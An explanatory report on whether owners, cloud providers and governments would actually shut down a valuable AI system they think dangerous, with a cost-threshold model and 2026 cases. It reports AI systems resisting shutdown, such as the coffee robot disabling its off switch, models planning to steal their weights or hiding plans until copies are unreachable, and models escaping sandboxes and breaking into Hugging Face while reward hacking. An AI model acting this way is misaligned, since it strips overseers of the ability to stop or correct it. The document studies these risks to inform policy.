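# Whether people would switch off a valuable AI system they had reason to think dangerous

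## What switching off an AI system means and who can do it

Switching off an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping the computers that run it, or cutting off access for the people and programs that use it. The systems at issue are large models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train at great expense and offer to customers over the internet. The owners of a dangerous system might not switch it off. It may earn a great deal of money while competitors run similar ones, experts may disagree about the danger, and the people able to act may each suppose that the decision belongs to someone else. This matters because people who doubt that AI could ever overpower humanity often argue that owners can unplug a system that turns dangerous.

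### Why shutdown looks like an easy win

The main reason for confidence that people could switch off an AI system working against their wishes is that it would have to keep running to achieve anything, while its opponents would only need to stop it and own the buildings, chips and power supply. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports that Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers a cutoff at a single site "probably technically trivial" because someone could unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

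The same asymmetry gives a goal-directed system a reason to resist. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, treats survival as a precondition of nearly any goal and borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee disables its own off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Whether a future system could defeat a shutdown is a technical question with its own literature. This report is about whether people would choose to use the switch, so everything below assumes that it works. Even then, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's worries remains, because a system might talk its overseers out of using a working switch.

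The assumption also rules out any model whose developer has published its weights for download. Weights are the stored numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model again, so nobody can switch off all the copies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) leave such models out of *Deployment corrections*, a study of how developers could rein in models already on the market, for this reason.

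### Having the option and using it

The shutdown option is the practical and legal ability to stop a system, whether or not anyone uses it. Much of the public argument about "kill switches" is only about this option. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2024) that world leaders should "build the off switch" by putting all the hardware that runs AI in a limited number of internationally supervised places. People who later came to see the danger could then shut everything down, though they would still have to decide to do so.

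In Hall's article, Vermeer doubts that people would switch off a valuable AI system they had reason to think dangerous. He argues that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives discourage using it, because a shutdown harms operations and competitiveness. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the same article that people would have to judge when to shut a system down, perhaps before they had all the information.

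A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to stop a system. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what even an official willing to issue one may have to find out. The official may need to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked.

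### The kinds of stop

Operators can stop an AI system at many points, from one chip to a whole data centre and from one network address to a large part of a network. Ji and colleagues warn that broader actions may do more collateral damage. The table sets out six kinds of stop in rough order of cost. It includes regulators, courts and governments on the assumption that they have the legal power to act, which varies by country and is often unsettled.

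| Kind of stop | Who can order it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one task | The user, the developer or the cloud provider whose machines run it | Start the task again |
| Restricting a model's use | The developer; a regulator or court | Change the settings back |
| Pausing training | The developer; the cloud provider, by withholding computers; a regulator, court or head of government | Resume from the last saved copy |
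| Withdrawing a model from customers | The developer; a regulator, court or head of government | Restore access |
| Deleting the weights | The developer; a court or regulator | Impossible without a surviving copy; otherwise train the model again |
| Powering down data centres | The data centre's operator; a regulator, court or head of government | Restore power and restart the machines |

O'Brien and colleagues describe restrictions on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. A developer can block particular accounts, cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs or prevent the model from acting on its own. It can also limit access to approved customers, so that an emergency service, for example, keeps its access while the public loses it. Some of these limits can take effect automatically, which matters when a failure unfolds too quickly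 for people to decide on a response.

A pause is a stop meant to end once stated conditions are met. A developer that pauses training keeps the unfinished model in storage and can resume later from the same point. Its customers notice nothing, because the models they already use keep running. The developer loses time, and its expensive chips may stand idle.

Withdrawal means taking a model out of service after customers have started using it, and how disruptive this is depends heavily on when it happens. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had many users who relied on it yet. They fear that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them, and they warn that in certain industries an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths. This is the problem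 of dependence, in which stopping a system would itself do serious damage because no substitute is ready.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company cut off everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, as Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Restoring access required permission but no new training.

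Deletion differs from a shutdown because a developer that destroys every copy of the weights has to pay to train the system again. If one copy survives on a backup or a partner's server, the deletion may achieve little. Lawmakers seem wary of such a final step. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by US representative Ted Lieu, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

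Cutting the power has the widest effect, since it also halts everything else running in the building. It may also have to happen in many places. The Indian Express, in *What is a kill switch* (2026), notes that AI systems run across data centres around the world, with backups designed to keep work going through an outage. Yet an operator can turn the power back on, whereas deleting a model that has already left the market disturbs almost nobody and may be permanent. A cautious decision-maker therefore has to weigh both how disruptive a stop would be and how hard it would be to reverse, because the more disruptive option is not always the harder one to reverse.

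### Who holds the switch

Ji and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a given way of stopping a system the "intervention owner", and they observe that this need not be the company that built the model. For most commercial models, the developer is first in line to intervene. It can end a task, restrict a model or withdraw it without asking anyone, and it usually knows most about what the model has been doing, but it also loses the revenue when it stops a model.

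The cloud provider, which rents computers to the developer, can cut off the developer's access to them. It would be cutting off a customer, and sometimes a company it has invested in. Rozenshtein describes Amazon as both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

Regulators can switch off an AI system only as far as the law allows. The June order probably rested on export-control rules. Rozenshtein finds that basis plausible on its face but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more sceptical that access to a model counts as a release of controlled technology. The legal basis is firmer in the European Union, where Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

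Courts can forbid a company to offer a model, and they can also allow it to be offered again by striking down a regulator's order. A head of government normally acts through ministers and agencies. In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment to a cyber security bill would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, in an emergency.

None of these public bodies directly controls the machines, so an engineer at a company has to carry out every shutdown order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown under the current American proposals, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

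### When stopping is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to compare these deciders. It uses five quantities:

- p is the probability that the system, left running, causes a given serious harm.
- L is the size of the loss if the harm happens.
- s is the share of the risk that this particular stop removes.
- k is the share of the loss that falls on the person or organisation deciding.
- C is what stopping costs that decider.

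A decider who leaves the system running faces an expected loss of p × k × L. One who stops it pays C for certain and still faces whatever risk the stop fails to remove, p × (1 − s) × k × L. Stopping is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

**p × s × k × L > C**

Dividing both sides by s × k × L gives the stopping threshold, the probability of serious harm above which stopping is worth its cost to the decider:

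**stopping threshold = C / (s × k × L)**

Suppose, for illustration, that a stop costs the decider $10 billion and the harm would cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that the stop removes the whole risk and the decider would bear the whole loss, so s and k both equal 1. The threshold is then $10 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.1%. The decider should therefore stop the system on a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and should expect nearly all stops at that level to be false alarms, in which the system would have done no serious harm.

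If s and k each fall to 0.1, the threshold rises a hundredfold, to 10%, even though the harm and the loss from stopping are unchanged. A developer that thought the chance of disaster was 5% would carry on, and its calculation would be correct by its own standards.

Both lower values are plausible. The share s falls to 0.1 if ten developers run equally dangerous systems and only one of them stops. It can also fall because users switch to other systems. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a newspaper explainer from September 2026, the law professor Thinh Nguyen describes how the software that directs an AI agent can switch to a rival company's model when its connection to the first one fails. The value of k is at most 0.1 if a company worth $1 trillion causes a $10 trillion loss, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If s × k drops below 0.001 in this example, the threshold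 exceeds 100%, and the decider has no selfish reason to stop even when disaster is certain.

C also depends on who decides. A regulator that orders a withdrawal gives up no sales, so its C may be far smaller than the developer's, and may be too small if the regulator ignores what customers lose. But it is rarely zero. Rozenshtein thinks the US government had its own reason to settle the June dispute quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. C also tends to be lower when a stop is easy to undo, because a false alarm then interrupts service for days or weeks and leaves the model intact.

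Most of the disagreement about whether people would use the switch is about p, C, s and k, and the sections below cover each one. Researchers dispute how much evidence it takes to establish p. C depends on how much users and the wider economy rely on a system, s depends on what rival companies and states do, and k depends on who makes the decision and what that person stands to lose.

The rule describes someone who calculates, but real decision-makers may not. A board may never put a number on p, and a minister may fear blame for a false alarm more than a small chance of catastrophe. Others may switch the system off when p is well below their threshold because the danger frightens them.

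## The case that people would use the switch

Many people who doubt that AI could overpower humanity assume that humans would step in first. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps AI researchers' most common reply to such worries. Alan Turing had already considered cutting the power "at strategic moments", though he put little faith in it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and "go about turning these computers off".

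Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes Schmidt approvingly in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He also quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who considers the risk improbable because five things would all have to happen before AI became a serious problem: humans would have to build human-level AI, the AI would have to understand its own workings, make itself superintelligent and start consuming resources, and people would have to "fail to pull the plug". But needing all five makes a disaster improbable only if they are fairly independent. They may not be, because a human-level AI system would be very valuable, which would make its owners slower to switch it off.

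Yann LeCun, another well-known sceptic, relies more on good engineering. In a half-joking post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compared a machine able to take over the world to a car with no brakes and an engine "that you can't turn off". He thinks only very careless engineers would build one. This is a reason to expect that a switch will exist, but it doesn't settle whether people would use it if they would lose a lot by doing so. Five further arguments are meant to show that somebody would.

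### One willing party may be enough

Schmidt spoke of "humans" in general, but his claim looks stronger once the holders of the switch are listed. A developer, a cloud provider, a regulator and a head of government may each be able to stop the same model without the others' agreement. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of acting on a given danger and that they decide independently. The chance that all four do nothing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one acts is:

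**1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%**

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that someone other than the developer can act. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira calls the government's reasoning "boneheaded" but welcomes the order as proof that "we can actually pause AI".

The 76% figure assumes that the four holders decide independently, but they would mostly see the same evidence, much of it from the developer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the evidence looks convincing. Each holder is 90% likely to act if it does and 10% likely to act if it doesn't. Each still has a 30% chance of acting overall, but the chance that at least one acts falls to 51%. If all four always decide alike, that chance is 30%.

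Shared interests have a similar effect. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it loses money when Anthropic does. A government that wants its AI industry to lead the world may be reluctant, for the same reasons as the companies, to see a system switched off.

Each holder may also control only part of the system. A cloud provider can shut down only its own machines, and a regulator's orders may have no force abroad. If each of the four controls a quarter of the machines, all four must act to stop the system entirely. If they decide independently, the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Shared evidence raises the chance, because whatever convinces one holder will probably convince the rest. In the example with the one-in-four chance of convincing evidence, the chance that all four act is about 16%.

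In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger is a "massive deal" would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

Having many holders of the switch also makes false alarms more common. If each of four independent holders has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless system, the chance that at least one will stop it is 19%. Developers would then have good reason to arrange their business so that no single outsider could stop them.

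### The operators would be among the victims

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people who ran the system and their families. Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made this argument as a doctoral student in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected this risk to make the institutions that develop AI careful. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side needs to be able to threaten the other. An AI catastrophe would destroy whoever caused it, so there is nothing to gain from threatening one.

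In terms of the stopping rule, this raises k, because executives stand to lose their lives as well as their company.

Grace uses a simple game to show how shared danger changes a race. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI system, at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. When that chance is 50%, a player can expect these results:

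| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to change course. Below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race in which building is always better. Above 90%, neither player should build, whatever the other does.

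Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten times the cost of building. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about an 8% chance of disaster instead of 45%. But the 90% figure stays the same, because a player who expects the rival to build faces the disaster anyway, and holding back only means losing the race as well. The fear of dying can therefore keep two cautious developers from starting, but it does much less to make one stop while the other carries on.

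Shah was not very worried about such races in 2019. In a later discussion of his newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he wrote that conversations with governance researchers had made him less optimistic about overcoming these races, though he was still broadly optimistic.

The argument also depends on what the operators believe. A chief executive who agrees with Winfield that catastrophe is improbable has little reason to fear for their own family, and the people least worried may be the most willing to run a dangerous system. The argument is weaker still for harms short of extinction, because a system that wrecked a foreign hospital network might leave its owners unharmed.

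### Smaller failures would come first

In the 2019 conversation, Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and developers would learn from those failures. A system that pursued the wrong goal without anticipating human interference would not get far, because "humans just turn you off". He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. But if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom might be 70% or more.

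In December 2025 he told Robert Wiblin that he still expected to see problems coming. He argued that capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the computing power and labour put into them, though progress could become very fast in calendar time if AI took over much of the research. A model's tendency to misbehave is less predictable and can change a lot from one version to the next. Google DeepMind therefore tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch. "If the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model," he said.

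Warning incidents can also shape opinion for decades. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts notes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and that opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. He cannot tell how much these events changed people's minds and how much they just gave existing opponents a memorable example.

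People who notice a problem do not always stop using the system, though. As an example of a community responding well, Shah cites the extensive research into the unfairness of many AI systems, which companies kept using in the meantime. He thinks the companies were right, because the benefits outweighed the harm. People who reason the same way about a more dangerous system may keep it running while they look for a fix. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI responded more strongly, pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

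### A pause needs less proof

A developer would need less evidence of danger to pause an AI system than to shut it down for good, because pausing loses it only some weeks or months of income rather than everything the system might have earned.

Suppose the possible harm is $10 trillion and the decider would bear all of it. A permanent shutdown that costs $100 billion and removes the whole risk is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1%. For a pause that costs $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.01% if it also removed the whole risk. A pause rarely does, because the danger returns when the system is switched back on unless someone has fixed it in the meantime. If the pause removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.1%, still a tenth of the threshold for the permanent shutdown. If nobody learns or repairs anything during the pause, it removes almost none of the risk, however cheap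 it is.

Grace thinks people underrate what they can do with extra time. Safety research would continue during a delay of a year or two, relations between states might improve, and public opinion could shift as quickly as it did in February 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In medicine, American health agencies called for a pause in using a Covid vaccine in 2021 and lifted it within two weeks.

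A slowdown might also leave most of the economic gains in place. Rodriguez and Cox present a July 2026 interview about "Plan A", a proposal to slow AI development while keeping the process reversible. The plan assumes that economic growth would still roughly double every year. If that is even partly right, slowing down would cost much less than giving AI up.

A pause loses this advantage if the decision-maker expects it to become permanent. Grace finds it hard to believe that research would never restart after a halt. But a company will treat a pause as close to abandonment if it fears that rivals will take its customers or that regulators will keep adding conditions.

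### People have given up valuable technologies before

Grace argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies", contrary to the common assumption that people will pursue any technology that is valuable enough. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists declared a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then agreed on rules for continuing. Many countries have also avoided cloning humans or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement.

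She concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think, and that restraint does not always require a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because few people want to. If running a certain AI system would probably kill its owner, good information about the danger might be enough to keep the owner from running it.

AI Impacts has looked for such restraint more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases the group had investigated by October 2023. They are shown below, with a last column added to show whether people were already using the technology.

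| Technology | Value forgone, as AI Impacts estimates it | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | No |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Yes, though much of the opposition was to new plants |
| Challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Rarely |

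The estimates are rough. In his summary of the lessons, Korzekwa puts the annual cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some cases. He thinks a bigger problem is that nobody may have been able to collect most of the value given up. A vaccine maker, for example, would not have earned the trillions of dollars that an earlier end to the pandemic was worth to society. Korzekwa expects AI companies to find it easier to profit from their technology, so they may be harder to restrain.

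Two of the three cases are mainly about declining to start something, which is easier than switching off a system that already earns money. Korzekwa points out that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have a strong incentive to refuse. But a regulator that stops a product already on the market faces angry customers and workers who know what they have lost. Refusing can also make later refusals easier. Countries that built few reactors did not learn how to build them cheaply, which made nuclear power less tempting. The developers of a successful AI system have already done that learning, and many researchers' careers depend on the system.

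Nuclear power is the closest parallel of the three, because Germany decided in 2011 to close working reactors and Japan shut down its own after Fukushima. Chlorofluorocarbons may be another close parallel. Manufacturers had sold these ozone-destroying chemicals for decades before governments restricted them. AI Impacts listed them as a plausible case but had not investigated them. These examples show that societies sometimes stop using things that make money.

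Restraint as strong as countries have shown towards nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Italy's ban on nuclear power reduced the total risk even though France kept building plants, since two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, countries that switched theirs off would still be at risk from any system that another country kept running.

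## The case that people would not use it in time

People who make the opposing argument can accept that the switch works and that its owners do not want to die. They expect the stop to come too late, or to cover too little, for four reasons:

- Evidence of danger arrives in pieces, and people can explain each piece away.
- The more people use a system, the more it costs to stop.
- A company or country that stops alone leaves its rivals running.
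- Nobody is clearly responsible for deciding.

When people explain the evidence away, their estimates of p in the stopping rule stay low. If nobody is responsible for deciding whether to switch the system off, perhaps nobody will do the calculation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case briefly in *Can we just pull the plug?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the most powerful models run in company data centres, and that "it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams". According to them, companies that caught models planning to steal their own weights decided that the model was too incompetent to succeed, or that the test was contrived, and did not take it offline.

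The pair also argue that a system smarter than people would hide its plans until copies of it were running where its owners couldn't reach them. Switching it off would then fail, so people would have to act earlier, based on what weaker systems had done. In a video from March 2026, an aide to the US senator Bernie Sanders asked why people couldn't just cut the power first. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) recounts the answers in *触媒としての人工知能*. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligent system would not attack people while it still needed them to run the power stations, and that it would notice any move to switch it off. Soares said that the world would not have the infrastructure to stop AI safely by the time it became a threat.

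### Every warning has another explanation

Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares call the response "a collective shrug" in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), another page on the book's site. They think this is partly because each incident happened in the least worrying way possible, with models misbehaving only some of the time, in artificial situations, and perhaps while playing a role. They also don't expect the danger to grow in visible steps, since a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

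Even a real disaster might lead to the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they suggest, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

The writer Gwern argued in 2023, when discussing Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". At that stage nothing terrible has happened, so anyone who already thinks the system harmless sees a small bug that the developer can easily fix. A reader quotes these remarks in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

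People were split in the same way over a much more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Many news outlets wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* (2026). She attributed the behavior to a badly designed reward in a system that was doing the task its developers had set. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, and that he was a little surprised many others hadn't reacted the same way, according to InfoCity's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026).

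Explaining findings away one at a time can be a mistake even when each explanation is reasonable. Suppose a system initially appears to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and its owner would stop it at 1%. Ten findings then come in, each twice as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Any one of them alone raises the chance only to 0.02%, so the owner keeps the system running. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about 9%. An owner who dismisses each finding before the next one arrives never combines them, and so doesn't stop the system.

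But the findings add up like this only if they are independent. If all ten came from the same kind of contrived test, a single innocent cause might explain them all, and a sceptic would be right to count them as little more than one finding.

Some people who worry about AI think a clear enough case would be hard to dismiss. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* includes the view that catching a model in a blatant attempt to subvert security and escape would be warning enough, but that milder versions would not. The Hugging Face break-in falls between the two, because the models defeated security measures but apparently only to get a better score.

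### Stopping gets more expensive

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expected AI systems to become as basic to daily life as the internet, which has no simple off switch. AI might run energy grids, or hold practical knowledge that would make it difficult to replace. People who had handed a task over would gradually lose the skills to take it back. Stopping a system could therefore become more disruptive every year, even if the system never changed. People might not even want an easy way to turn off an AI system that ran a power grid, because the switch would make the grid less reliable.

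Hendrycks and his co-authors also expected some users to resist switching AI systems off. They compared AI with Bitcoin and illegal websites, which survive because many people want them to. Others might come to believe that AI systems have rights and that switching one off is something like murder.

The comparison with Bitcoin doesn't fit commercial AI very well. Nobody can close Bitcoin down because no single owner controls the machines that run it, whereas a known company controls the weights of a commercial model. The model's fans can make stopping it more expensive for the company by complaining, suing or taking their money elsewhere, but they cannot keep it running against the company's wishes.

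AI safety writers have identified six properties that make a system hard to unplug, including dependence. The table adds a column on whether each would still matter to people who had a working switch.

| Property | How it makes stopping harder | Does it affect the will to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Somewhat, by leaving little time to decide |
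| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power, or see the power but not the harm it may do | Yes, because nobody stops a system that looks harmless |
| Robustness | Backups keep it running when one part fails | Very little |
| Dependence | Stopping it damages other things that people value | Yes, and the people who would lose out have a reason to object |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection guard it | Partly, because threats, propaganda and laws work on people |
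| Expansion | It grows or copies itself faster than people can remove it | Very little |

Robustness and dependence come with ordinary commercial success, even if the system is not hostile. Developers want their services to survive power cuts, and they compete to make products that customers rely on. Owners can reduce dependence by keeping a substitute ready or by planning how to limit the damage of a shutdown. It is less clear what anyone could do about robustness, since a system with no backups would often fail its customers.

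### Rivals carry on and nobody has to decide

A company that stops may achieve little if others continue. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), thinks removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%. The company's researchers would probably join competitors, and cloud providers would find other customers for their chips. Development might even speed up, because the leading project would have more of the talent, while the most safety-conscious company would have lost its influence.

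Alexander's figure is about AI development as a whole. If only one company's system is dangerous, switching it off removes most of the danger, whatever its competitors do. The argument from rivalry is strongest when several companies have equally dangerous systems or soon will. Not everyone at the leading companies thinks stopping alone is pointless. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI consiglia di rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli AI*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company would suspend further expansion on its own if necessary, though he thinks broader action is needed too.

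Theft can have the same effect as competition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* describes a podcast in which Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warns that slowing down in the middle of very rapid progress would be "very costly and painful". He thinks security at the leading companies is too weak, so if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. He also doubts that the people who assess risks and govern AI would notice in time that things were going wrong.

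Somebody also has to order the shutdown, and people who say that "we" can always unplug AI rarely explain who that would be. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress in July 2026, would create an emergency shutdown power and make a single Commerce Department official responsible for enforcing the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that if that official has no interest in enforcement, nobody else, including the states, can step in.

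### Would a serious incident change people's minds?

Rohin Shah is optimistic largely because he expects people to learn from small failures. Nate Soares argued against this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), using Covid-19 as his test case. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, to push governments towards better policy on dangerous biology. He saw this as a practice run for AI.

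One obvious target was gain-of-function research, which includes work that makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. The pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and killed tens of millions of people, and Soares thought the research had little support beyond the enthusiasm of half a dozen scientists. If governments could not agree to ban it even then, he argued, they would not restrain AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it and more abstract dangers. By 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

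One reply he considered was that governments might need to do only something small and imprecise about AI, but he could not work out what that would be. Another was that cautious advisers might be more senior by the time of the next crisis. He had some sympathy with this second reply, though he doubted such advisers have much real influence.

Readers of the post countered that governments had acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks, and had dealt with the Y2K computer bug and the weapons left behind by the Soviet Union. One reader thought governments respond better when a threat could affect the decision-makers personally, when the harm is sudden, and when a response is already available. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better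 than they ever had.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the example of gain-of-function research in *Will there be warning shots?* By August 2025 the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They allowed that a minor AI disaster could still provoke a harsh response if officials had a plan ready. As a precedent they cited the Iraq war, which some American officials already wanted before September 11 gave them an excuse.

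The pandemic is a good test of whether governments can agree on a worldwide ban, but a poor test of whether a company would stop its own system, which requires no treaty. One of Soares's readers suggested that a warning might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in policy. Another set up a prediction market, which gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Something much like this seems to have happened after the Hugging Face break-in, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of development, as InfoCity reported.

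A warning can fail even if people notice it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning will lead to an adequate response.

### Delay or permanent inaction

Most of the argument supports the view that people would stop the system late or partially, rather than never. Suppose an owner would at first switch off the system at a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and this threshold doubles every year as more people rely on the system. The evidence initially suggests a 0.05% chance, which triples every year. The table compares that owner with one who explains away two thirds of the risk, and shows how the threshold changes if stopping removes only a tenth of the risk because rivals carry on.

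| Year | Chance of harm on the evidence | Chance after explaining two thirds away | Threshold if stopping removes all the risk | Threshold if rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.45% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 5 | 12% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 6 | 36% | 12% | 6.4% | 64% |

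If stopping removes all the risk, an owner who accepts the evidence stops in year 2, and one who explains most of it away stops in year 5, when the real chance of harm is already about 12%. If rivals carry on, neither ever stops, because the chance of harm at which they would stop passes 100% in year 7.

In this example, denial delays the shutdown and rivalry prevents it permanently. Dependence can do either. Here it only causes a delay, because the evidence grows faster than the loss from stopping and eventually convinces the owner. If the loss grew faster, an owner who was not convinced at the start would never be. An agreement that stopped all the rivals together would bring the threshold back down, and so would a substitute that made the system easier to do without. Even a three-year delay would be too long if the disaster happened in year 4.

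### How the 2025 claim has aged

Events in 2026 partly contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's account of companies explaining incidents away. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said that the "rogue model" had been shut off for good. OpenAI later withheld its latest model because of safety concerns, as Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for slower development, NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

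The point about revenue still holds. OpenAI took these steps with models that were still in training or not yet released, so no customer lost a product they were using. Holding back a finished model does cost a company sales, but nobody has yet built a business on it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from paying customers because of a government order. After its two-week pause, OpenAI also released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, though with stronger protections against misuse for hacking.

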